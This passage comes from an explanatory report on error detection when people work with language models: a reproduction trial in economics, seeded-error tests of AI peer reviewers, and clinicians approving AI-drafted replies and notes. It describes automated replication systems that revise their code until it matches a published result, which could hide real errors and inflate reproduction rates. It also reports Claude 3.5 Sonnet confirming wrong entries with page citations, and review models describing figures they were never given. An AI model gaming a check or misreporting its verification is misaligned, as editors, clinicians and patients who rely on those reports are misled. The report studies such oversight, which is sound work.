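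The evidence that AI-assisted teams found more minor errors is much weaker. After adjustment, they found 0.31 more per team, with an interval from 0.46 fewer to 1.08 more. In an earlier draft of the paper, the human-only teams found more minor errors (1.42 versus 0.94), while the gap in major errors was proportionally about the same as in the final version. It would be unwise to conclude that ChatGPT helped teams find more minor errors in exchange for missing more major ones.

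Even so, a simple count of findings could mislead a journal. Human-only teams found an average of 2.70 errors each and AI-assisted teams 2.14, a fall of about a fifth. But major errors made up 63% of what the human-only teams found and only 35% of what the AI-assisted teams found. An editor who didn't sort the errors by severity would see a modest decline in the total and miss the much larger drop in major errors.

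The *detection rate* may not have fallen by as much as the count. Brodeur and colleagues also calculated the share of known errors that each team missed, which averaged 84.6% across all teams. AI-assisted teams missed 4.2 percentage points more than human-only teams, but the interval runs from 5.3 points fewer to 13.7 points more. This share seems to give major and minor errors the same weight, which may explain why the difference is smaller than in the count. The adjusted differences imply that human-only teams found roughly 22% of the known errors, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%. Even the human-only teams, who did best, therefore missed nearly four in five known errors.

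Teams did not clearly raise more false alarms when they used ChatGPT. After adjustment, AI-assisted teams reported 0.36 fewer false errors than human-only teams (p = 0.248), and AI-led teams reported 0.22 more (p = 0.642). The average across all teams was 0.68. For AI-led teams, the confidence interval includes an increase of more than one false error per team. But their main weakness seems to have been that they found too few errors, and many reported none.

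The AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors and raised no more false alarms. They may have been worse at spotting faults, or they may have wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. The trial can't show which, because there is no count of the correct pieces of code that a team might have wrongly reported. Either would be a problem for a journal that needs to know about a serious mistake before publication.

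### What the reproduction rate measures

A team succeeded at reproduction if it ran the original code and got numbers in line with the article. It did not have to correct any errors. Suppose a study reports that a training scheme raised wages by 12%, but the code accidentally leaves out participants who lost their jobs, and the correct figure is 5%. A team that runs the code and gets 12% has reproduced the result, but it finds the major error only if it notices that participants are missing. ChatGPT could help a team get the code running without helping it find the error.

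The organisers had also reproduced every chosen result before the events, with only small changes such as updating file paths. So when a team failed, the fault lay in its check, not in the study. The task was like the invoice example with only correct invoices. The 94% and 91% are the shares of reproducible results that teams confirmed, and do not measure how often a team would notice a result that does not reproduce. If a journal treated every failed attempt as evidence against a paper, its false-alarm rate would be 6% with human-only teams, 9% with AI-assisted teams and 63% with AI-led teams.

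Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study across ten top economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's checks. They suggest that a 37% success rate could make the AI-led approach useful for a first pass where human review costs too much. That seems reasonable if a journal uses a successful reproduction only to skip the work of getting the code to run. If it also treats the success as a reason not to read the code, it skips the part of the check where the AI-led teams did worst. The AI-led teams also showed no savings, since they had about as many people as the other teams and took roughly twice as long to reproduce a result.

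### Why assisted teams may have missed more

The trial randomised access to ChatGPT, so it can show that access made a difference, but it was not designed to show why. In an exploratory breakdown by type of error, AI-assisted and human-only teams found almost the same number of errors in data preparation (p = 0.993). AI-assisted teams found 0.60 fewer errors in the regression analysis, the step that estimates how one factor relates to another (p = 0.072), and 0.34 fewer transcription errors, such as a printed figure that has lost its minus sign (p = 0.318). None of these differences meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the shortfall may be concentrated in the regressions or spread more widely.

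Lack of time seems an unlikely explanation. The AI-assisted teams that reproduced their results took about an hour and a half on average, which left more than five hours for the other tasks. Teams could leave early, though, and they may have stopped looking sooner if ChatGPT found nothing more. That would resemble code review, where reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments added few issues of their own. But the teams here had more freedom to decide what to delegate, because ChatGPT did not give every team a list of suspected faults.

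Brodeur and colleagues raise the possibility that teams differed in effort because participants knew which condition they were in. Skilled programmers in a human-only team may have worked harder because the result reflected on them, while those with ChatGPT may have left some of the responsibility to it. In that case, part of the gap would come from motivation rather than ChatGPT's output. A journal that gave its checkers ChatGPT might see the same effect, since they would also know they had the tool.

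In focus groups in April 2025, AI-assisted participants said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as writing routine code and locating files, but kept control of the reasoning. They also felt it had sped up their work, although the measured times to reproduction show no such gain. The groups had only 25 participants across all three conditions, and all already knew the trial's main results, so their accounts are weak evidence about the cause.

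People with more AI experience may be hindered less by using AI, or may even benefit from it. AI-assisted teams with more experience found their first errors sooner than those with less (p = 0.067 and 0.070). The most experienced AI-assisted teams also appeared to find errors faster than human-only teams and to find more minor errors, but these differences were not significant and the groups were small. The organisers did not assign experience at random, so researchers who had used AI a lot may also have been better programmers.

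The number of prompts is also a poor guide to good use. In the final paper, AI-assisted teams that sent fewer prompts found fewer errors of both kinds, but in the earlier draft they found more. Neither version supports advice to use ChatGPT more or less often. To learn whether training would close the gap, a firm would have to randomise who receives it.

### How far the results apply to newer systems

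The teams mostly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window. AI-led teams struggled with invented reasoning, long rounds of debugging and limits on how much text the model could take in at once. A current coding agent can open the files, run Stata or R where they are installed, read the error messages and try again without anyone copying text back and forth. The 37% reproduction rate is therefore out of date as an estimate of what AI can do, and Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound. During 2024, they saw no clear improvement in the AI-led teams relative to the human-only teams, although the gap in reproduction had narrowed slightly by the last event.

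The AI-led condition is also a poor guide to human oversight. People normally oversee a model by comparing its work with the sources, which these teams were forbidden to do. The study's design therefore kept *h*, the share of unflagged errors that the person still finds in the escaped-error formula, close to zero. The low detection rate mainly measures what ChatGPT found in 2024 when its users could not see the material.

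The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams has fewer problems of this kind, but it has other limits. Participants received co-authorship of the paper however well they did, and no payment for finding errors, which may have led some teams to do less work and rely more on ChatGPT. The events used only twelve studies, which the organisers did not choose at random. A professional checker may also have more than seven hours or know the field better. Still, the participants were researchers working on real published studies, which makes the trial more realistic than most experiments on AI-assisted review.

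No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether AI-assisted teams still find fewer major errors. Later work has mostly tested reproduction. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues built a set of 221 tasks from studies in four disciplines. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, reproduced a large share of the findings. Unlike Brodeur's trial, the set includes studies that nobody can reproduce because data are missing. But an analysis can be wrong even when no data are missing and the code runs, and an agent that reproduces findings well could still be poor at noticing such mistakes.

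Some automated systems might even make these mistakes harder to find. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a system that writes code, runs it, and revises it after an error or a mismatch until the output matches the published result. The paper argues that this catches errors a single reading would miss, and it probably does catch many of the system's own errors. But in the training example, a system that included every participant would get the correct 5%, which doesn't match the article's 12%. It would then revise its code until it got 12%, perhaps by leaving out the same people.

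The mismatch could be useful if the system kept a record of it. A person who saw that a sensible first analysis gave 5% would have a reason to check how the original authors chose their sample. A system that returns only the final match would hide that clue, and its reproduction rate would look better as a result.

Brodeur and Barbarioli, who co-authored the trial, are more optimistic about automation in *The Replication Engine*. They propose that AI agents check studies at the moment of publication, and they write that modern models can identify subtle errors that escape human review. That may be true of current agents, but the document is a proposal and does not test them. A journal could test the claim by giving the same studies, with known major errors, to agents, to people working alone, and to people working with an agent. It would need to score whether they find the errors separately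 from whether they reproduce the results.

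## Language models as reviewers of scientific papers

Before accepting a paper, a journal or conference asks a few researchers in the field to read it and recommend a decision. These peer reviewers mostly work from the text alone, whereas the teams in Brodeur and colleagues' trial also had the data and code. Peer reviewers also have more and more to read. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Some conferences have responded by testing language models as reviewers or as assistants to human reviewers.

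The most direct way to test whether a model notices errors in papers is to plant some. In most such tests the model reviews alone, so they measure only the share of errors that the model flags (*a* in the escaped-error formula). They don't measure how many of those flags an editor would act on (*c*) or how many of the remaining errors a human reviewer would find (*h*).

### How a seeded-error test works

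A researcher introduces an error into a number, sentence or equation in a real paper and records the change. A model reviews the altered copy. A judge, now usually another model, then uses the record to check whether any of the review's comments describes the planted error.

Comments that match no planted error are harder to classify, because papers contain errors of their own. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published machine-learning papers, and it flagged at least one mistake in 99% of them. The researchers examined 316 of the flags themselves and confirmed 263 (83.2%) as real mistakes, most of them fairly minor. So a comment that matches no planted error may well be right, and someone has to check it against the paper.

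These studies report the share of flags that are false, because a paper has no obvious number of correct statements from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. That share depends partly on how many errors the paper contains. If a checker raises two false flags and eight correct ones on a careless paper, 20% of its flags are false. If it raises only two false flags on a flawless paper, 100% are false.

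### One hundred errors in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types, ranging from faulty statistics to unsupported claims about cause and effect. The models found the first set too easily for the test to be useful, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. The final detection rates therefore partly reflect how hard Litvak chose to make the test.

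The best system, GPT-5.5 set to reason at length, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Another commercial tool, Refine.ink, found 57 at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents. Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors and says nobody checked all 100 errors by hand. Still, Litvak cites a similar test by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, covering eight subject areas, in which the best configuration found 71.6% of the errors.

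Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one of the seven, Litvak had removed a paper's statements that the study was preregistered (its plan was published before it was run) and that the paper reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

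A missing statement is hard to notice because, unlike many wrong numbers, it doesn't contradict anything else in the paper. A doctor approving an AI-drafted note has the same difficulty with omissions. Giving the model a list of statements that every paper of a given kind should contain might help, but Litvak did not try this.

Litvak also did not measure false alarms. The best system wrote 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and perhaps seven of those 51 described planted errors. An editor who spent five minutes on each comment would need more than four hours per paper, and it is unknown how many of the other 44 would be worth the time. Without the longer reasoning, GPT-5.5 wrote 704 comments and found 66 errors. The systems that found more errors generally also wrote more comments, so some of the difference between them may come from the number of comments they wrote.

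### Error type and severity

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false flags. They took 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and made three altered copies and one clean copy of each. Every altered copy had up to four errors, one of each type:

- A citation error misreports what another paper found.
- A numerical error might be a pair of swapped digits.
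- A mathematical error might be a flipped sign in an equation.
- A general error might be an abstract that contradicts the main text.

This gave 177 errors in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning.

The table shows the percentage of errors found by some of the twelve systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested. The short instruction was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had 978 lines. Claude Code could run calculations and download cited papers. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, combines models from three companies and always retrieves the cited papers. OpenReviewer-8B is a small model trained on past conference reviews.

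| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short instruction | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instruction | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.5, short instruction | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5, long instruction | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 81.1 |
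| Claude Code, long instruction | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 73.3 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The four columns by error type cover astrophysics. Each type has about 45 errors, so most of those figures are uncertain by 10 percentage points or more in either direction.

In astrophysics, citation errors were the hardest to find, probably because the evidence is in another document. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and found 26.7% of these errors. Skepthical, which had to read them, found 46.7%. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had learned enough of that literature in training to recognise many of the false citations. A firm that wants a model to compare invoices with purchase orders should probably require it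 to open the orders, since giving it access may not be enough.

Zubeldia and colleagues also graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle error might change the second decimal of a result, and a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. Nearly every system found blatant errors more often than subtle ones. Skepthical, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with the long instruction, still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. The small models trained on past reviews missed over 95% of even the blatant ones. These grades mix how visible an error is with how much damage it does. A hard-to-spot flipped sign could ruin a result, so a system that catches most blatant errors may still miss serious ones.

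On the clean copies, less than 9% of flags in astrophysics were clearly false, excluding those from the small models. In machine learning, the share ranged from 3.5% to 22.7%. Half of all the false flags were about mathematics. Among the larger systems, 30% of the mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with the long instruction found 91% of the planted mathematical errors in machine learning, so a model's warnings can need the most checking for the type of error it finds most reliably.

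Nearly all of these judgements came from models and computer programs. Skepthical's own module was used to determine which mathematics flags were false. The only comparison with a human judge covered the planted errors in one paper. It would be useful to have mathematicians rate the same flags.

The share of false flags can also mislead when the number of flags changes. In machine learning, the long instruction cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13% even though an editor would have had fewer false flags to deal with.

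### High scores and missing comments

Two further tests found much lower rates. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which anyone can download and run. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and left the contradicting evidence in each paper so that a careful reader could find the errors. The models found 12.1% of them when given an ordinary request for a review. A one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper raised this to 22.2%.

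The models also scored 165 submissions from 1 to 10. Human reviewers had given a group of clear rejections an average of 3.4 and a group of clear acceptances an average of 6.8. Working from the text alone, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. An editor screening papers with these scores would learn very little about which to reject.

Adding the figures made the reviews worse at finding errors, and the scores went up slightly. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had not received. One of the two models, Pixtral-Large, also proposed the planted errors and judged whether the reviews had found them. Its judgements matched a human's in 92% of a sample of 63.

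In *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), a model reads a paper section by section, keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes, and writes its review from that log. The researchers tested it on 115 papers, each in three altered versions with one logical error apiece. Its reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, compared with 2% to 21% for six other systems.

Fang and colleagues then examined 150 of the errors that the reviews had missed. When the planted error was a conclusion that did not follow from the results, the problem appeared in the log in 44% of the missed cases, but the system left it out of the review in favour of other criticisms. If that sample is typical, the log contained about 59% of the wrong conclusions (the 27% in the reviews, plus 44% of the other 73%). Many of the wrong conclusions were therefore missing from the reviews because of the system's criterion for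 reporting errors, rather than because it failed to notice them.

An editor could ask to see the log as well as the review. She would find some errors that the review missed, but she would have more to read, and some of it would be wrong. Two human reviewers checked 172 log entries that the reviews cited and found that 22 misrepresented the paper. For example, the system sometimes read a number from the wrong row of a table. When the system missed errors in results, about half the time it had accepted the text's account without comparing it with the table.

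### Why rates from 1% to 81% can all be correct

| Test | Planted errors | Found by the reviewing systems | Flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 in psychology papers | 30% to 71% | not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 1.1% to 70.6% | under 9%, without the small models |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 1.7% to 81.1% | 3.5% to 22.7%, without the small models |
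| Alharbi | 145 in machine-learning papers | 12.1%, or 22.2% when told to cross-check | not measured |
| Fang and colleagues | 345 logical errors, one per altered copy | 2% to 27% | not measured |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 in copies of five machine-learning papers | 60% | 16.8% |

Detection rates depend partly on the model. Given the same astrophysics papers and the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Instructions also matter, more for some models than others. The long instruction raised Gemini's detection rate in machine learning from 11% to 51%. In astrophysics, it barely helped GPT-5.5, which did better with a shorter version, at 68.9%. A firm can't assume that a prompt that helped one model will help another.

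The mix of errors in a test can change the detection rate even when the system and the papers stay the same. With the long instruction, GPT-5.5 found about 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 18% of the citation errors. Zubeldia and colleagues used almost equal numbers of each error type, and the overall rate was 61%. If three quarters of the errors had been citation errors, it would have been about 33%. No one knows the true mix of errors in published papers, so we can't tell from these figures what share of real errors a system would catch.

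The detection rate also depends on the scoring rule. Fang and colleagues counted an error as found only if the review listed it as a weakness and the judging model was highly confident of the match. The rate would have been much higher if they had accepted an entry in the log. A company choosing a tool by its advertised detection rate would need to know all of this, and would probably do better to test the tool on its own documents after planting the kinds of errors it worries about.

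### Pooling several models

In Litvak's pooled results, the other systems found 22 of the 29 errors that the best system missed. Running the same model three times added nothing, although Litvak notes that different settings might have changed that. Pooling seems to help because the models have different weaknesses.

But the models also missed some of the same errors. Seven of the 100 errors got past all of them, when even one would have been very unlikely if each model's misses had been independent of the others'. Adding another similar model would probably not fix this. A human reviewer who knew that the models tend to overlook omissions could spend her time on those and leave the arithmetic to the models.

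Pooling can also multiply false alarms, for the same reason that it finds more errors. Suppose a paper makes 200 correct statements and each of five models wrongly flags 8 of them (4%). Pooling adds no false alarms if the models all flag the same 8, but if their mistakes are independent, the pooled list will contain about 37. The 11 configurations whose results Litvak lists wrote 3,641 comments in total on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, but someone would have to merge them and check the rest.

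An editor could act only on problems that two models report. This would remove many false alarms, but it would also discard the errors that only one model found, which are the reason for pooling. In Bianchi and colleagues' checker, a second run of GPT-5 instead examines each flag from the first and removes those it classifies as mistaken. After this filtering, 83% of the flags were correct and the checker found 60% of the planted errors. Such a filter can also remove correct flags, so a test should measure both how many real errors stay flagged and how many false alarms the filter removes.

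### Asking a model to confirm human entries

Comparing a table of entries with its sources is a narrower task than reviewing a paper and closer to the invoice example, so a model might do it better. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried such a comparison in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, while preparing a review of research and policy documents about health in urban planning. A researcher had copied details from the documents into a table. The team put deliberate errors into the entries for ten documents, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the table and the documents and asked it to compare them carefully.

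The model found 2 of the 39 errors. All ten publication dates were wrong, and it confirmed nine of them. The team had also swapped whole rows and columns, which put the wrong text in 40 cells. The model detected none of these and cited page numbers as the source of the misplaced entries. A reviewer who is told that an entry is correct and given a page reference seems less likely to check it herself than one who sees only that the entry wasn't flagged.

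Earlier in the study, the same model had extracted the publication years from the same ten documents without a mistake. It could evidently read the dates, but it did not reliably compare them with the human entries. This suggests using the model for re-performance, in which it extracts the dates without seeing the human entries and a spreadsheet compares the two sets. If the model had read the dates as well as it did before, this comparison would have caught all ten wrong dates.

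The method would work less well for complicated entries. When the model had to find passages about a policy's strengths and weaknesses, it missed most of what the researcher had found. The two tasks also differed in that the model extracted data from one document at a time but checked the table against five at once. The study was small, its method was deliberately simple, and the model dates from 2024, so the 5% detection rate isn't a reliable estimate for current systems. But a firm can easily repeat the test by changing ten dates in its own records and asking its current model to confirm them.

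### Conference trials

Conferences have run much larger studies, although they mostly measured other things. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected half of the roughly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive AI feedback. The system sent comments on 18,946 of them. These comments were about the review, not the paper, and pointed out vague criticism, rude remarks and questions that the paper already answered. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to suggest new criticisms.

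Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. Being selected for feedback made reviews about 14 words longer on average. Researchers who did not know which version was which rated the revised reviews as clearer and more informative, and discussions between authors and reviewers grew longer. Thakkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers caught in the papers or whether the feedback reduced false alarms. It may have done so, since it told some reviewers that the paper already dealt with their objection.

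At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some of the papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to look for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Acceptance rates were nearly identical (27.0% and 26.5%), as were scores and reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior researchers who oversaw the reviews rated their quality slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

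The trial did not measure how many errors reviewers caught, and the acceptance rate is not a substitute for that measure, just as the merge rate was not in code review. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported using one in a forbidden way. The trial therefore compared less use with more use, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if reviewers could openly ask a model to look for errors.

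A pilot at AAAI-26, another large AI conference, did have a model write full reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system produced all of them in less than 24 hours. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and organisers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey measured perceived accuracy. Zubeldia and colleagues list the pilot among projects that also tested a system with planted errors, but such a test doesn't show whether the conference's human reviewers caught more errors when they had the AI review. Perceived quality can be a poor guide to error detection. Human evaluators preferred ProReviewer's reviews to those of every competing system on three of four quality measures, although it found only about a quarter of the planted errors.

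None of the seeded-error tests described here asked human reviewers to find the same errors, so they can't show whether 27% or 71% is better than a person would do. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. That flaw may have been unusually hard to spot. But if human reviewers miss most errors of this kind, *h* is already close to zero and a model can't lower it much. Even a system that finds a quarter of the errors could then be a large improvement, provided an editor can pick out the correct flags from fifty comments per paper.

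## Clinicians approving AI-drafted messages and notes

In many American clinics, a language model now writes the first draft and a clinician checks it, whereas in peer review the model comments on work that people wrote. Patients send questions through a portal, a secure website connected to their medical record, and the model drafts a reply. The clinician can send the draft, edit it or write a new reply. Other systems record a consultation and draft the clinical note from it.

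A doctor who writes her own reply about a medicine has to know the dose, so she will often open the record. If an AI draft already gives a dose, she can send the reply without looking. Writing also makes her think about what the reply should contain. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) quotes an eye surgeon who kept wondering "Am I forgetting something?" while writing answers from scratch. A finished draft is less likely to raise that question. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, describes clinicians as shifting from author to editor. The clinician remains responsible for the text.

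The model may also have less information about the patient than the doctor does. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* describes a setting in which the model had access to a patient's medications but not the clinic notes. Its drafts often lacked appropriate follow-up questions. A doctor who knows the patient may notice what is missing, but a colleague covering for her would have to read the notes first.

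No second model comments on these drafts, so *a* in the escaped-error formula is zero and *E*(1 − *h*) errors escape. Without AI drafts, the doctor writes the replies herself and usually nobody checks them. Suppose she would make 10 errors in 100 replies, and would find 30% of the errors in AI drafts. If 100 drafts contain 20 errors, 14 escape. If they contain 10, 7 escape. Even with weak checking, AI drafts can therefore reduce the number of escaped errors if they are good enough.

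### Seeded errors in a simulated inbox

Biro and colleagues measured how well doctors check such drafts in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PC Med Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

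Another summary, epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), describes the errors as objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. If these ranges describe the four drafts separately, as seems likely, five to seven physicians caught each error, a detection rate of 25% to 35%, and at most five caught all four. Even so, 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

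All of these figures measure errors missed by physicians who had AI drafts, so they can't show whether the same physicians would have sent fewer faulty replies if they had written every reply themselves.

The simulation, in which 22% of drafts were faulty, may not have exaggerated how often drafts contain errors. In Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, a physician reviewed 100 drafts from Stanford's patient portal and found errors in 57. The researchers had deliberately included many drafts that an automated checker had flagged, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But they cite earlier work that found clinically consequential errors in a third to a half of model outputs.

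The most dangerous errors are rarer. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with hypothetical cancer patients in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. A doctor could get used to fixing minor faults and rarely see an error this serious.

### Drafts compared with writing from scratch

Sharma and colleagues' experiment included a condition without AI. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a third typed instructions telling the model what to change. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them.

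| | From scratch | Direct editing | Instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the doctor changed | none supplied | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Answers rated harmful, out of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Mean length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Mean seconds per answer | 52.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 |
| Mean seconds when the doctor changed the draft | none supplied | 50.2 | 85.3 |

Answers that started from a draft also received significantly higher ratings for accuracy and completeness. AI drafts therefore seem to have improved the final answers in this experiment, although doctors left most drafts unchanged. Part of the improvement may come from length, since an answer of 90 characters has little room for warnings. The researchers did not seed any errors, so the raters may have missed the same errors as the editing doctors. The questions were also general, so the experiment can't show what happens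 when a doctor stops opening the patient's record.

Some doctors left advice in place that they would not have given themselves. One would have told patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, but kept the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". Hospitals may welcome more uniform advice, but they would need to decide which period is right, because otherwise patients will be given whichever one appears in the draft.

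The time savings came almost entirely from drafts that doctors did not change. Editing a draft directly took about as long as writing an answer, while unchanged drafts took about 21 seconds each, calculated by subtraction. That is probably long enough to read 60 words, so doctors could have read the drafts before approving them. But because doctors save time mainly when they find nothing to correct, they have a reason to check less carefully.

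### Use, editing and time in live systems

Clinicians in hospitals that have introduced these tools ignore most of the drafts. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, a report on one of the first pilots, average use after five weeks was 20%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health workers at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of drafts. Their use rose from 12% to 20% as developers refined the prompts. Hu and colleagues list a deployment where use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses.

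When clinicians use a draft, they usually change it. In that last deployment, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a nearly universal need for edits across live pilots. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians sent 35% to 45% of drafts unedited. That rate is much higher, but it covers only four faulty drafts, whereas the 2.6% is a share of all the drafts the live system produced, including those nobody used.

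There is little evidence that the drafts save time. The early pilot found no change in the time clinicians spent reading, writing or replying, although they reported a lower workload and less emotional exhaustion. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, those with drafts spent longer reading messages and wrote longer replies, but did not reply any faster. The longer reading time could mean that they checked the drafts carefully, or only that they had more text to read.

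The New York system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that staff never answered, which gave them more to read for no benefit. Dartmouth researchers compared AI replies with real ones and report in *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that physicians may spend longer editing an AI reply than writing their own.

### Why editing is a poor measure of error detection

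A hospital can easily calculate how much of each draft its clinicians change, because the software stores both versions. But heavy editing is weak evidence of careful checking, because most edits cut or add material rather than correct what the draft says. Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions of redundant detail across the two editing conditions, 43 additions of missing or local information, and only 27 corrections of incorrect or ambiguous content.

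Important corrections can also be tiny. GPT-4o's draft answer to a question about cataract surgery said that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye. One doctor changed that sentence to say that surgeons do use needles for some steps, and edited nothing else. Changing "1 week" to "2 weeks" changes only two characters, so a measure that counts changed characters would rank it far below deleting a polite closing line.

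In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, seven to nine of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so 11 to 13 changed something in it. Only five to seven dealt with the error. Roughly half of the physicians who edited a faulty draft therefore left its error in place, and a hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would have overestimated the detection rate by about a factor of two.

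Unused drafts are just as ambiguous. A doctor may discard a draft because she noticed a dangerous mistake or because she wanted to write a shorter message. Deliberately adding errors to some drafts would help distinguish these reasons, provided that a safeguard kept the errors from reaching patients.

### Omissions in notes from recorded consultations

The usual tool for clinical notes is an ambient scribe, software that records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient. A language model then selects what matters and arranges it as a note. The errors are mainly omissions and hallucinations (statements with no basis in the conversation).

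O'Kane and colleagues report hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences. About 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At those rates, a 200-sentence consultation with a 40-sentence note would produce, on average, about seven omissions (one serious) and 0.6 hallucinations (0.3 serious). Serious omissions would therefore be more common than serious hallucinations, even though each omission is less likely to be serious.

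An AI-drafted note may leave out a patient's penicillin allergy without any sign that something is missing. AI peer reviewers similarly failed to notice that statements were missing from papers. To catch the omission, the doctor has to remember the conversation or return to the recording, which the software may have deleted to protect privacy. Having been in the room helps her, but by evening she may have seen twenty other patients.

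There is also no single correct list of what a note should contain. O'Kane and colleagues found that different scribes agreed on only 35.8% of statements about the same consultation.

Notes that clinicians write themselves are incomplete too. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which 50.5% of the patient problems that staff discussed never reached the record. In another comparison, AI summaries omitted less than those written by clinicians, but contained more irrelevant and invented material. Ambient scribes may therefore reduce omissions. But a doctor who leaves something out of her own note may have decided it didn't matter, whereas she may not know what the software left out.

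One remedy is for the doctor to compare the note with a checklist. O'Kane and colleagues recommend one that includes diagnosis, consent, medication and the advice given on when to seek further help. The doctor could also write down the three or four most important points before opening the draft, which would be a small form of re-performance.

Software can also supply a comparison. Chen and colleagues gave their automated checker up to five earlier replies to similar patient messages as examples of what clinicians usually include. With these examples, it found 57.8% of the specific errors the physician identified, up from 29.4% without them. But 56% of the errors it reported did not match the physician's, so a doctor would have many doubtful warnings to read.

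### The source of the 63.6% and 7.8% figures

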